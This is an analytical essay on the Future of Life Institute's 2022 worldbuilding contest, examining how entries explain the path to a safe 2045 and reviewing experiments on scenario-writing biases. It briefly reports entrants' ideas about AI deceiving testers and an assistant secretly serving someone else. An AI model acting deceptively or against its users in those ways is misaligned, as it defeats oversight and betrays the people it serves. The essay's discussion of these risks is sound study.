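A near-disaster was very useful to entrants under FLI's rules, although FLI wanted optimism and didn't require one. Entrants started with the governments of 2022, which weren't cooperating on AI, and had to end with a world that had kept AGI safe while the US, the EU and China stayed rivals. Something had to change those governments' minds. A catastrophe might do it, but the rules forbade one. Years of negotiation might too, but they are hard to fit into two events a year. A near-disaster stays within the rules and is frightening enough to explain why the governments agree to a treaty.

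The scare becomes less destructive across the four entries. Wood's AI-driven riots kill more than 10,000 people, while Wagner's war causes a day of panic and the loss of a few ships. The warning in To Light requires no deaths because it is only a forecast.

This plot has some historical support. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the US and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests above ground. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries agreed on a convention to warn one another about nuclear accidents. But these were modest steps, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads went on growing until the mid-1980s. The closest precedent for Wagner's Delhi Accords is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, even though Hiroshima and Nagasaki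 had been destroyed only a year earlier.

Other scares have little or no effect. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and the public didn't hear about it until the 1990s. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but countries didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they did so without the US. Wagner thought governments had handled Covid badly, yet he made his plot depend on a scare, although it comes after his reforms.

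There is also a well-known argument that AI won't provide a clear warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made it in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The essay starts from a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 38% of groups of three did, because each person saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm works by making it acceptable to react, and Yudkowsky thought AI would only ever produce ambiguous signs like the smoke. Wagner described the Flash Crash War as a fire alarm, so his entry includes the kind of warning Yudkowsky said would be missing, though this doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong.

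The details of a scare also matter, because people have to draw the right lesson from it. The obvious response to the Flash Crash War is to slow the military systems down or keep them away from the fleet, much as the US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Wagner's timeline, governments instead merge every leading AI project in the world to solve a different problem, AI whose goals differ from ours. Wagner uses prediction markets and AI analysts to connect the two problems, but the leap is still large.

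Burden's example for Core Central is worse as a warning, because nobody in the story he borrowed knows that the copyright AI has done anything. An incident that nobody notices wouldn't lead to more funding for safety research.

Yass thought hardest about why the warning has to come from a test before release. He expects AI systems to start making and pursuing their own plans quite abruptly, and he told the Future of Life Institute that people "don't get to try again" if they get that moment wrong. If so, no accident would be both serious and survivable, so an accident couldn't serve as the warning. In his story, researchers learn to find and decode what a system knows so they can question it without its noticing. He admitted that this may be very hard with systems built on language models, which learn to imitate liars before they have any reason to care about the truth. His plot also needs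 rival governments to believe the test result, which a lab with a dangerous product would have a strong reason to dispute.

A near-disaster on its own is convenient because the writer can choose its timing and scale, and doesn't have to explain how anyone persuaded a reluctant government. It also relies on luck, as Kokotajlod complained on the forum, since nobody can ensure that a crisis stops just short of disaster.

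A scare in a timeline becomes an argument when the writer says what people had prepared beforehand. Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. Wagner's governments have spent 14 years improving how they make decisions, and Yass's researchers have built the tests. Even Wood's Singularity Principles already exist when the riots of 2023 make people interested in them. FLI could act on any of these preparations in the real world, whether or not a scare ever came. Core Central is the weakest of the four here because Burden has the research start only after the scares.

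### Losers, failed treaties and reversals

In most of these histories, few people resist, and they do so only on their own behalf. Yass said that very few people refuse Brightmoss, and regretted never having made this clear. In Computing Counsel, a movement called neo-asceticism boycotts addictive AI-made entertainment, but its members later accept a treatment that removes their sex drives. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are angry at first, but Mark L. explained in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?* that the anger fades after years of good advice from AI.

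People with the power to stop a change rarely try to in these timelines. Dictators and technology companies lose out in Core Central, but Burden gave them no plan to prevent it. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, he was asked about the campaigners who want to keep their own AI systems and called them a problem "for further down the road". According to a reader's notes from BlueDot Impact, countries in Core Central face sanctions if they reject rules requiring safe and explainable AI. This implies that some do reject them, but the reader gave up on understanding the entry, so the notes may be unreliable on the details.

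Only one international commitment fails, the one in Wood's timeline after the cyber war of 2024. No country in any of the nine histories is known to join a treaty and then leave it, although the US has left the Paris climate agreement twice since 2020. The lack of failed reforms is even odder in Peace Through Prophecy. Its provinces try different kinds of government and the best ideas spread, which requires some provinces to choose badly, but Wagner mentions only that the experiments go better than expected.

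The timeline format may partly explain why failures are scarce. A treaty that collapses and has to be replaced takes up three events and returns the story to where it was after the first. Interviews also focus on highlights, so the full timelines may contain failures that nobody discussed. FLI's demand for a bright future is a weaker explanation, because the ground rules allowed for "ongoing challenges" and Hall of Mirrors won a prize with a collapsing dollar and a public that can't agree on what is real.

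Henry Shevlin of the Core Central team told the Future of Life Institute that he admired the science-fiction series The Expanse for the constant fighting between its factions, and that he had tried to give his team's world similarly messy politics. Even so, every government in that world adopts the same AI system within three years.

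## Do the timelines explain the changes or only date them?

In five of the nine entries, countries set up an accord or agency for AI. We can learn little from this repetition about whether the entrants worked out why the countries would join. To find out, we have to follow one chain of events from beginning to end.

### Four tests

Transition reasoning explains how a change happens, where a milestone list only dates it. Four tests make it easier to look for it in one event at a time:

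1. Actor: the writer names somebody who brings the event about and gives them a reason to want it.
2. Dependence: the event needs something that happened earlier in the same timeline.
3. Resistance: the writer says who would oppose the event and how its supporters get past them.
4. Removal: if the writer deleted the event, something later in the timeline could no longer happen.

Wood's timeline dates a bestselling AI novel to 2035 but doesn't explain it. The timeline doesn't identify who writes the novel or who wants it, and the novel doesn't depend on any earlier event. No author or publisher objects to it, and the rest of the timeline would be the same without it.

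The dependence and removal tests check an event's links to what comes before and after it. The first event in a chain can't pass the dependence test and the last can't pass the removal test, so those failures matter little. The resistance test is probably the hardest, because the writer has to imagine an intelligent person who wants the story to go wrong.

### Wood's democratic alliance

Wood's alliance of democracies appears in four entries of his timeline on dw2. The table gives the result for each entry on its own. An arrow marks a result that changes when his answers to the question sheet, also on dw2, are included.

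| Event | Actor | Dependence | Resistance | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: the G7 becomes the D16 | partly → yes | no | no → yes | yes |
| 2030: the D40 admits Russia, adopts a new index and revises the human rights declaration | no → partly | yes | no | no |
| 2032: the D40 sets up a monitoring system | yes | yes | partly → yes | no → yes |
| 2034: the D90 enforces the Singularity Principles | yes | yes | no → partly | no |

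The dated lines pass 6 of the 16 checks clearly, and the answers raise that to 10.

The 2023 entry lists the principles that the sixteen members proclaim, but doesn't explain why seven rich countries would open up their club that year. According to Wood's answer, the members want to act without being vetoed at the United Nations by countries that pay "only lip service to democracy."

Russia's entry in 2030 depends on the fall of its president in 2026, so the timeline explains that change. But neither Russia nor the Index of Human Flourishing comes up again after 2030. In his answers, Wood calls the revision of the human rights declaration one of the alliance's first projects, so it must have taken about seven years. The United Nations drafted and adopted the original in about two. Presumably someone objected to the revision, but Wood doesn't say who.

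The monitoring system of 2032 is the best-explained step. The timeline and the answers together show that the conflicts of the 2020s led to it and that a reluctant public came to accept it. A later event also depends on it, because the alliance can't punish violations of the Singularity Principles without a way to detect them.

Wood also gives a good account of why countries would accept the principles in 2034. Their leaders understand how things could go wrong, much as Carl Sagan and his colleagues made leaders see the danger of nuclear winter in the early 1980s. The leaders in Wood's timeline also see that the restrictions won't block useful products and that everyone else has to obey the same rules. The shared rules matter because fear of cheating is a common obstacle to arms control.

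The 2034 entry fails the removal test, because the line for 2038 would read the same if Wood had deleted the D90. The D90 alliance exists to prevent a dangerous AGI, but it disappears from the timeline just before AGI arrives. In 2038 the AGI makes itself a hundred times more intelligent, and nobody in the timeline asks the D90's permission or checks anything. The D90 ought to be checking exactly this kind of step, since in Wood's answers people have by 2045 given up the "right" to experiment with technology before a full safety analysis.

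### Wagner's race to the Delhi Accords

Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, reprinted parts of his answers to the question sheet but left the year-by-year timeline on the contest's website, so the fair comparison is with Wood's answers, not Wood's dated lines. The title borrows a term from project management, where the critical path is the sequence of tasks in which any delay delays the whole project. Wagner was therefore trying to write a history in which every event would pass the removal test.

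| Event | Actor | Dependence | Resistance | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: China encourages local governments to automate with AI | partly | no | no | yes |
| After 2024: governments copy one another's reforms | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2030s: governments nationalise AI labs | yes | partly | no | partly |
| 2038: the Flash Crash War | yes | yes | doesn't apply | yes |
| 2040: the Delhi Accords | yes | yes | partly | yes |

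Wagner doesn't say why China starts its campaign, but he explains in three parts why the reforms spread:

- Even weak AI makes it cheap to predict, plan and administer things accurately at scale, so governments have a use for it at once.
- Neighbouring cities and rival superpowers copy whatever works, because they want the same economic growth.
- Each improvement in how a government makes decisions makes the next one easier to adopt.

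The second part is the best reasoning in either history because it gives every new government its own motive, so nobody has to persuade them one by one. Policies have spread this way in China before. The country opened four special economic zones in 1980, and their success helped persuade its leaders to open 14 coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984.

The third part is much weaker. Wagner's example is a prediction market that recommends replacing the US electoral college with a national popular vote, in which people can approve of as many candidates as they like. Such a forecast might be right, but abolishing the electoral college takes a constitutional amendment ratified by 38 states, some of which benefit from the present system. Earlier recommendations to abolish it haven't overcome that obstacle.

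Wagner's account of politics in 2045 has the same gap. Congress no longer passes laws directly, and China's highest body is a Central Committee made up mostly of provincial governors. Members of Congress and the few leaders who today rank above the Central Committee would have had to give up or lose power, and Wagner doesn't describe how that happened. He does describe mechanisms that let a community go ahead with a change and compensate the people it harms, but these are among the reforms, so they can't have helped to pass the first ones.

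Wagner had admitted this problem on the forum. In a note of caution after his answers, he wrote that for ideas like futarchy to work in the real world, people have to persuade organisations, find the cases where the ideas work best, and then expand them. His history has no dated event in which anyone does this work.

He does much better on the removal test. Without the race to govern better, the Flash Crash War still happens, because the armed forces adopted AI for their own reasons, but governments respond as feebly as they did to Covid-19. Without the war, governments that paid too little attention to AI's goals throughout the 2030s have no urgent reason to merge their labs. Without the accords, truly superhuman designs appear a few years later in competing national labs.

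The terms of the accords also answer some likely objections. Companies and individuals keep access to AI of nearly human ability through an approval system, so countries that sign don't have to give up most of its benefits. The controls on chips and supercomputers follow those on uranium and long-range missiles, so inspectors have something to copy. The signatories even cap economic growth so that they don't compete over it, which would keep the leader's economy from pulling away from its rivals'. But Wagner also describes the 2045 economy as "preposterously hot", so the cap must be generous. He also doesn't explain why the leading country would accept any cap, beyond the fear of extinction that leads it to negotiate.

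Wagner's path also needs a lot of time. He conceded that better government comes slowly and might help a great deal with AI by 2070 but not by 2030. In his history, the reforms have 14 years to spread before the war. If AGI came in the early 2030s, governments would face it before most of the reforms had happened, and his explanation of why they respond well would no longer hold.

### What the format does to causes

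The timeline rule gives every year the same weight. AGI exists by 2036 in Wood's timeline, and he lists two events a year both before and after it arrives. In the year when the AGI passes beyond human understanding, the other event he lists is the wide use of rejuvenation therapies.

Listing two events for every year is an odd way to depict a world that is supposed to be speeding up. In the slow takeoff that Rohin described on the forum, the economy could be growing by 9% in 2040 and 41% in 2045. If notable events kept pace with growth, an entrant who listed two for 2040 would need about nine for 2045. The rule set only a minimum, so Wood could have added more, but a form with two slots for every year encourages entrants to list two. His statistics show the acceleration better than his events do, since several of the statistics change much faster in the 2030s.

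Giving each year equal weight also puts most of the effort into years that nobody can do much about. FLI hoped for ideas it could pursue in the present, but only 12 of the required 48 events fall between 2022 and 2027.

Short entries are a problem too, but entrants had more room than FLI's two-word sample event suggests. Neither the launch post nor the contest's later page set a maximum length for an event. Wood's entry for the D16 is 50 words long but doesn't explain why the G7 agreed to it. However, ten of his 14 events from 2022 to 2028 use wording that ties a cause to an effect, such as "leads to" or "as a result of", compared with only five of the 34 events after that.

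The format was the same in both periods, so it can't be the whole explanation. In 2022 Wood knew enough about Russia, Korea and Taiwan to imagine what might follow from the tensions there. Working out what would follow from phones that transmit thoughts is much harder. Wood seems to stop giving causes at about the point where his knowledge of the present no longer helps him.

The fixed ending also affects the timelines. Every entrant knew the state of the world in 2045 before writing the first event, and FLI wanted people to work backward from it. This method is sound if the writer keeps asking what must have happened just before, but not if the writer only looks for a year with a free slot. Knowing which side won also makes it easy to leave out the side that lost. Even with the question sheets included, only two of the nine events in the tables clearly pass the resistance test, while six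 or seven pass each of the others.

A timeline can include a date for AGI without any events that explain it. *World Building Contest*, a prospective entrant's planning page, has a copy of the ground rules with a note beside the one about AGI, assuming that somebody will announce it publicly in late 2026. The links to the timeline come further down the page. The events have to fit around the assumed date, and nobody in the story has yet done anything to bring AGI about.

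That planner also kept the timeline in a spreadsheet and the answers in a separate document. FLI's form encouraged this split between dates and explanations. Wood ended his timeline by telling readers that three follow-up posts contained more of the reasoning. Someone who reads only the timeline learns about a surveillance system but not the distrustful public, and about a D90 but not the sanctions. The split also makes mismatches easy to miss. In Wood's entry, for example, developers adopt a rule against AIs seizing one another's resources years before the alliance enforces anything.

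Wagner avoided this by putting the years 2024, 2038 and 2040 in his answers, so a reader can follow the order of events without opening the timeline. Each answer was under 250 words, though.

After becoming a finalist, Yass posted a long appendix, explaining that the format of the whole entry "didn't quite give me the opportunity to lay out all of the implementation details". He wondered whether fiction itself was the cause. He also admitted doubts in the appendix and described some of the worst risks he had noticed, which he had thought irresponsible to discuss in a piece for the public. So a timeline can lack opponents and failures because the writer deliberately left them out, and a contest for hopeful futures gives writers a reason to do that.

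### What the rule does well

The strongest argument for the timeline rule is that it makes gaps in a history visible. The gradual arrival of AGI sounds reasonable in Wood's answers, and readers can see only from his dated events that nothing in his history creates it.

The data points are even more useful for this. In his answer about wealth, Wood wrote that inequality falls in the 2030s because of better politics, which gives a reader little to check. But his figures for Americans outside the labour force let a reader calculate how many people have to stop working each year, then ask what they live on and whether any government in the timeline has arranged it in time.

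The rule also pushes entrants to put a date on AGI. The ground rules allowed any year up to 2040, and the choice determines how many years of life with AGI an entrant has to explain. The planner who assumed late 2026 would have had to explain about 18 years, while Burden's team had to explain about five. Without dates, both could have written that AGI came "some time ago". Wood's timeline doesn't include AGI's arrival, but he still had to commit to a latest possible year.

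The third benefit is that entries in the same format are easier to compare. In principle, a judge could put 144 versions of 2030 side by side, but it is less clear that readers want to. BlueDot Impact published one reader's notes on three winning entries. The notes summarize To Light as a sequence in which tests identify risks, people use the results to win support for a slowdown, and countries then cooperate. The reader kept the order of causes for two entries and some of it for the third, but wrote down no years. One person's notes are slight evidence, and this person found the exercise less helpful than expected. Still, the notes suggest that readers remember the order of causes, which the rule didn't ask for, more than the dates.

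### Did any roadmap reach FLI's policy work?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped that the entries would lead to real policies, so one way to judge the roadmaps is to look for a policy that came from one. FLI's own accounts of the contest don't report any. On its project page, dated 22 November 2022, some months after it named the winners, FLI described a podcast series and other media work that would bring the winning worlds to life. It still hoped that the worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives".

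FLI also avoided endorsing the ideas themselves. Before the deadline, Yelizarova had said that it wasn't pushing for any particular future. When the podcast series began in September 2023, FLI added a note to Wagner's episode telling listeners not to take its ideas as positions FLI endorsed. The note is sensible for a contest with such varied winners, but an organisation wouldn't usually attach one to a policy it had adopted.

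The closest thing to a result is the Windfall Trust, a Future of Life Institute project on sharing the wealth that AI might create. One of the institute's staff profiles, *Anna Yelizarova*, lists her as leading both the contest and the trust. Another adds that she oversees research on the economic effects of AGI and works on the future through scenario planning, worldbuilding and the design of institutions. The trust's subject overlaps with the entries, six of which have people receive money without working. But neither profile connects the trust to an entry, and the basic idea is older than the contest. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies promise to share any extraordinary profits.

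The entries may still have had some influence, since people who read 144 futures may think differently afterwards without being able to say which one changed their minds. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been willing to trace ideas to an earlier event. On FLI's podcast about the contest rules, Aguirre described the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, where 40 or 50 people invented a future world under similar ground rules. They came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does for a client. Aguirre credited the exercise with two published papers and some initiatives that FLI was considering. If one of the contest's roadmaps had produced something similar, FLI would have had good reason to mention it.

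Some people thought that the goal was a mistake from the start. Czynski argued in the comments on the launch post that it is harmful to use "fictional evidence" to decide which projects are worth pursuing, and worse when the rules require the fiction to be cheerful. When Wagner presented his entry as a case for reform, a commenter replied with a 2021 essay by Lizka Vaintrob, which concludes that the effective altruism community shouldn't spend resources on promoting futarchy. A better account of how to reach futarchy wouldn't settle whether it is desirable.

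The 2019 idea of an assistant that secretly works for somebody else also came about differently. Aguirre recalled that the participants wrote stories and played people living in the future, and he didn't mention a year-by-year history. A person can notice the problem with such an assistant while imagining an ordinary day in any year. FLI's contest asked for two such days as well as a timeline, so it could have produced an idea in the same way without the timeline's 48 events.

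## What do experiments show about writing a path to a fixed outcome?

Czynski's warning about "fictional evidence" implies, in part, that people who write or read a cheerful history become more confident in it than they should be. Psychologists have tested claims like this since the 1970s and mostly found support for them, though their tasks were much smaller than writing a 24-year history. For example, participants explained the result of a football match or planned how to get ready for a date.

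### A cause makes an event seem likelier

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

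Another of their tests is closer to the contest. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, and that July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the second group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with something that might lead to it. The table gives the average (geometric mean) estimates.

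| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

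The forecasters rated the longer Soviet story more than three times as likely as the shorter one, even though the longer story includes everything in the shorter one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each person saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter statement to mean a break in relations without an invasion. Yudkowsky then asks how many details the reader's favorite futurist adds to each prediction.

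Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students and had them rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The version with the motive has to be less likely, since he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

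Transition reasoning starts with an actor who has a motive, but adding one can make a history more convincing while making it less probable. This is awkward for anyone who prefers transition reasoning to milestone lists. If Wood had written that campaigners won referendums on ranked-choice voting after legislators blocked it, his history would have been more convincing than "more states adopt ranked-choice voting", but less probable, since states could adopt it in other ways. Including the campaigners is useful because readers can then ask whether they could really have won.

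Some psychologists doubt that people in these experiments misjudge probability. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean something like "believable", and a feminist bank teller is a more believable Linda. Asking how many people in a group fit each description, instead of how probable each one is, also makes the error much rarer. But misreading can't explain every error, because Tversky and Kahneman also ran tests without the word "probable". When 60 students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% still picked the longer one. In a dice game with a real $25 prize, 65% of 125 players bet on a six-roll sequence when they would have had a better chance of winning with five of the same rolls.

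The dispute matters less for the contest than for psychology. FLI asked for plausible worlds, so a judge who found a detailed history more plausible was doing what FLI wanted. A problem would arise if someone at FLI later took an entry's plausibility as evidence that its policies were likely to work.

### The odds of 48 events

If an entrant lists the minimum of 48 events, and each independently has a 95% chance of happening as described, the chance that all 48 do is 0.95^48, or about 8.5%. If each event has a 90% chance, it is about 0.6%.

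These assumptions are very generous, because an entrant whose 48 events each had a 95% chance would get only two or three wrong on average over 24 years. Of the ten events that Wood dated to 2022–2026, the two for 2022 clearly happened on time and most of the others didn't. Wagner worried that a story with a 0.001% chance might mislead people. A story of 48 independent events has roughly that chance if each event has a chance of about 79%.

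But events in a good timeline aren't independent. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*, and a link between them can make that second number much larger. Take Wood's monitoring system of 2032 and the enforcement of his Singularity Principles in 2034, with some invented odds:

1. The monitoring system has a 20% chance of existing.
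2. Enforcement is impossible without the system and has a 50% chance with it.
3. Enforcement therefore has a 10% chance overall, which is half of 20%.
4. Both events also have a 10% chance of happening, because enforcement never happens without monitoring.

Somebody who treated the two as independent would multiply 20% by 10% and get 2%, a fifth of the right answer.

Dependence between events can make a whole timeline much more likely. For example, the 48 events could form six separate chains of eight. The first event in each chain has a 90% chance, and each later one has a 99% chance if the event before it happened and no chance otherwise. The whole timeline then has about a 35% chance, compared with 0.6% for the independent events. Each event on its own has an 84% to 90% chance, so the individual events are no likelier than the independent ones.

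| Assumption about the 48 events | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| Independent, 95% each | 8.5% |
| Independent, 90% each | 0.6% |
| Independent, 79% each | about 0.001% |
| Six chains of eight, 90% for the first event and 99% for each later one | 35% |
| 95% each, with all happening or none | 95% |

Links between events can also lower the odds that they all happen. In Wood's timeline, countries promise in 2024 to prevent another cyber war, and a second one breaks out in 2028. If the promise does any good, it makes the second war less likely, so the chance of both events is smaller than the product of their separate probabilities. And if each event in a chain depends on the one before, none of the later events can happen without the first.

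I think most forecasters would say that the tiny probability of one exact history should count very little against an entry. Any detailed account of 24 years has a tiny probability, including an account of the 24 years before 2022. A good 2045 could come about in many ways, and its probability is the sum of all of theirs, but the entrant has described only one. The low probability is a warning to readers who find a long timeline convincing, because each extra event gives the timeline another way to fail.

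### Treating the outcome as certain

The contest's ground rules required entrants to assume a good 2045 and explain how it came about. A much-quoted result appears to support this approach. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promoted a planning exercise called the premortem, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

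Collins, in *The premortem*, an online guide to the technique and the evidence for it, disputes Klein's wording. According to Collins, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who thought it might happen, but the three researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the figure doesn't support Klein's "correctly". Someone who would have thought of ten reasons for a peaceful 2045 might think of thirteen, and the extra three might all be bad.

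In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed badly and lists the causes. The contest sets the same task but with a successful outcome. Collins describes two experiments on premortems. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that had come as a surprise in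 the real project.

Of the experiments here, the torpedo study is the most similar to the contest, because small teams of adults wrote answers for a panel that judged creativity and plausibility. But that panel knew what had gone wrong in the historical project and could check the teams' risks against it, while FLI's judges could not compare entries with what actually happens in 2045.

In studies summarised on a conference poster, *Problems with Premortems* (2021), imagining that a plan had failed reduced people's overconfidence, but they blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. An entrant who asked how a hopeful world might collapse could easily do the same, blaming a rival government before looking for a flaw in the entry's own institutions.

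### Explaining one outcome, or two

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments and concluded that explaining or imagining a possibility also makes people more confident that it is true. He argued that they temporarily assume it is true and judge how well it fits the evidence, neglecting alternatives that might fit just as well. Any task that makes people treat a claim as true should therefore have this effect, including writing under the contest's ground rules.

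*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested a remedy. In its third experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division of the 1993 season, then estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Before estimating, some wrote an explanation for an Expos win, while others explained an Expos win and then a win by a second team.

| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would win |
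|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their own choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Fans who explained in writing why the Expos would win their division rated the team's chances 23 percentage points higher. Explaining a different team's win as well removed nearly all of that increase, unless the other team was the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win. The Phillies won the division. With 115 people spread over six groups, the individual figures are rough, but two larger experiments had similar results. In one, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter whose records showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Students who explained why risk-takers make better firefighters came to believe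 it, and those who explained the opposite tended to believe the opposite. Students who explained two of the possible relationships ended up with beliefs close to those of students who had explained none.

FLI asked each team for one history. The obvious way to apply this result would be to add a second, unhappy history that the team found believable. A less gloomy one might also work. In the remaining experiment, with 548 students, Hirt and Markman found that explaining a narrow win and then an easy win by the same football team was enough to remove the bias. FLI's judges read many different routes to 2045, so they may have been less prone to the bias than an entrant who spent weeks on one.

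The entrants' own comments only partly fit the experiments. After writing their histories, Wagner and Vassar still considered them unlikely. Both had thought about AI risk for years, and knowledge seems to reduce the bias. Among the baseball fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball raised their estimates less. Yass became more hopeful about the geopolitical problem, as Koehler would predict. That could be the bias, or he could have found a good idea. Telling which would have required his estimate from before he started writing.

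### Planning from the end

Aguirre wanted people to jump to 2045 and then work out what led there. Project managers recommend a small-scale version of this because they say it exposes missing steps and obstacles. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested it in four experiments in *Backward planning*. They told some participants to plan a task from the last step back to the first and others to plan from the first step onward, and gave a third group no direction. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

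| Experiment | Task | Backward | Forward | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 232 students | Get ready for a date (imagined) | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2: 136 students | Write a 12-page paper (imagined) | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 3: 147 students | A real project of their own | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 4: 187 online workers | A real project of their own | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

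In all four experiments, backward planners expected to finish with less time to spare. Their predictions were also more accurate in the last experiment. Among the 125 people who finished their projects in time for a follow-up, forward planners had been too optimistic by almost two days and backward planners by about a fifth of a day.

The first two experiments closely resemble the timeline rule. Participants filled in a form with a box for every half hour before the date, or for every day before the paper was due. Backward planners in these experiments also expected more trouble. For the date, for example, they rated obstacles at 4.3 out of 7, against 3.8 for the others. The effect didn't appear reliably in the third and fourth experiments, which replaced the boxes with a single open space and the imagined tasks with real ones. Either change could be responsible. All three groups in the first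 two experiments had boxes, so comparing them doesn't show whether filling in every interval helps people think.

According to the review by Wiese and colleagues, some earlier studies found that breaking a task into parts made predictions more realistic, and others found no benefit. The method seems to work less well when the parts look easy or the task is far off, and both may be true of a one-line timeline entry for 2038. In one earlier study, asking for a detailed plan made people more optimistic. Prompting people to think about obstacles doesn't reliably help either, perhaps because those who want to finish early find reasons to dismiss the obstacles.

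The benefit of planning backward was a better estimate of when people would finish, but contest entrants couldn't use it because FLI had fixed the start of the history at 2022 and the end at 2045. A student who notices that the library will be closed on Sunday can expect to finish a paper a day later, but an entrant who notices that a treaty would take 15 years to negotiate has to speed up the negotiations or choose another treaty.

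*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planning also increased people's motivation and their expectation of reaching a goal, and made them feel less pressed for time. This is consistent with the other experiments, since a person can expect to finish later and still be more confident of finishing. One of FLI's aims for the contest was to make people more hopeful, but the finding may not carry over, because students can reach their own goals mostly through their own work, unlike a treaty between the US and China.

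The two forms also had different rules for empty periods. Wiese and colleagues told participants to write "no plans" for any half hour or day when they wouldn't be working on the task, while FLI put entrants at a disadvantage if they left more than one year blank.

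## How have other contests handled the years in between?

Three years before the contest, the Future of Life Institute wrote a timeline of its own for the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit. Participants received *Introduction to Earth 2045*, a short description of an imagined 2045 that ends with an "extremely incomplete" history of the years 2021 to 2044. Five of those years are blank, and one of the participants' tasks was to debate the history and add to it.

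### A finished world with an unfinished history

Earth 2045 looks much like the 2045 of the later contest. In both, AGI exists, and the US, Europe and China keep one another in balance. In 2019 FLI told participants why AGI doesn't upset that balance, while the 2022 entrants had to work it out themselves. In Earth 2045, each power has a vast system of AI services under human control. Together the three systems and the people who run them hold all the nuclear weapons, keep to agreements they can verify, and stop anyone else from building a rival superintelligence.

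FLI's timeline has 27 events, with 23 in the 15 years to 2035 and four in the nine years after that. All five blanks are in those last nine years. FLI may have left the later years open to give participants something to do.

Most of FLI's events, unlike many of Wood's, are linked to one another. The longest chain is about the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits above a very high level. The money goes to a Windfall Trust in which every person on Earth holds one share.

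- 2023: The first company signs the clause.
- 2025: All the major American and British AI groups have signed, and the trust opens.
- 2033: A US company's profits trigger the clause for the first time.
- 2034: The trust reaches 1% of GDP.
- 2039: It reaches 5% of world GDP.
- 2044: It reaches 20%.

Each step needs the one before it, so the chain does well on two of the four tests for transition reasoning, dependence and removal. It fails on resistance. Signing costs a company almost nothing in 2025, when its profits are far below the threshold. By 2044 the trust amounts to 20% of world GDP, which is twice the whole 2019 world economy because FLI assumed that GDP had grown tenfold since then. The companies paying for it would have a strong reason to escape a promise they made about 20 years earlier, but none of them tries.

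A second chain leads to AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. A company markets the idea in 2029, industry groups write standards in 2031, and in 2032 the EU and the US adopt the standards and nearly everyone has an assistant. Aguirre remembered the summit's participants coming up with these assistants, but FLI had already put them in the introduction, so the participants probably developed the idea rather than invented it.

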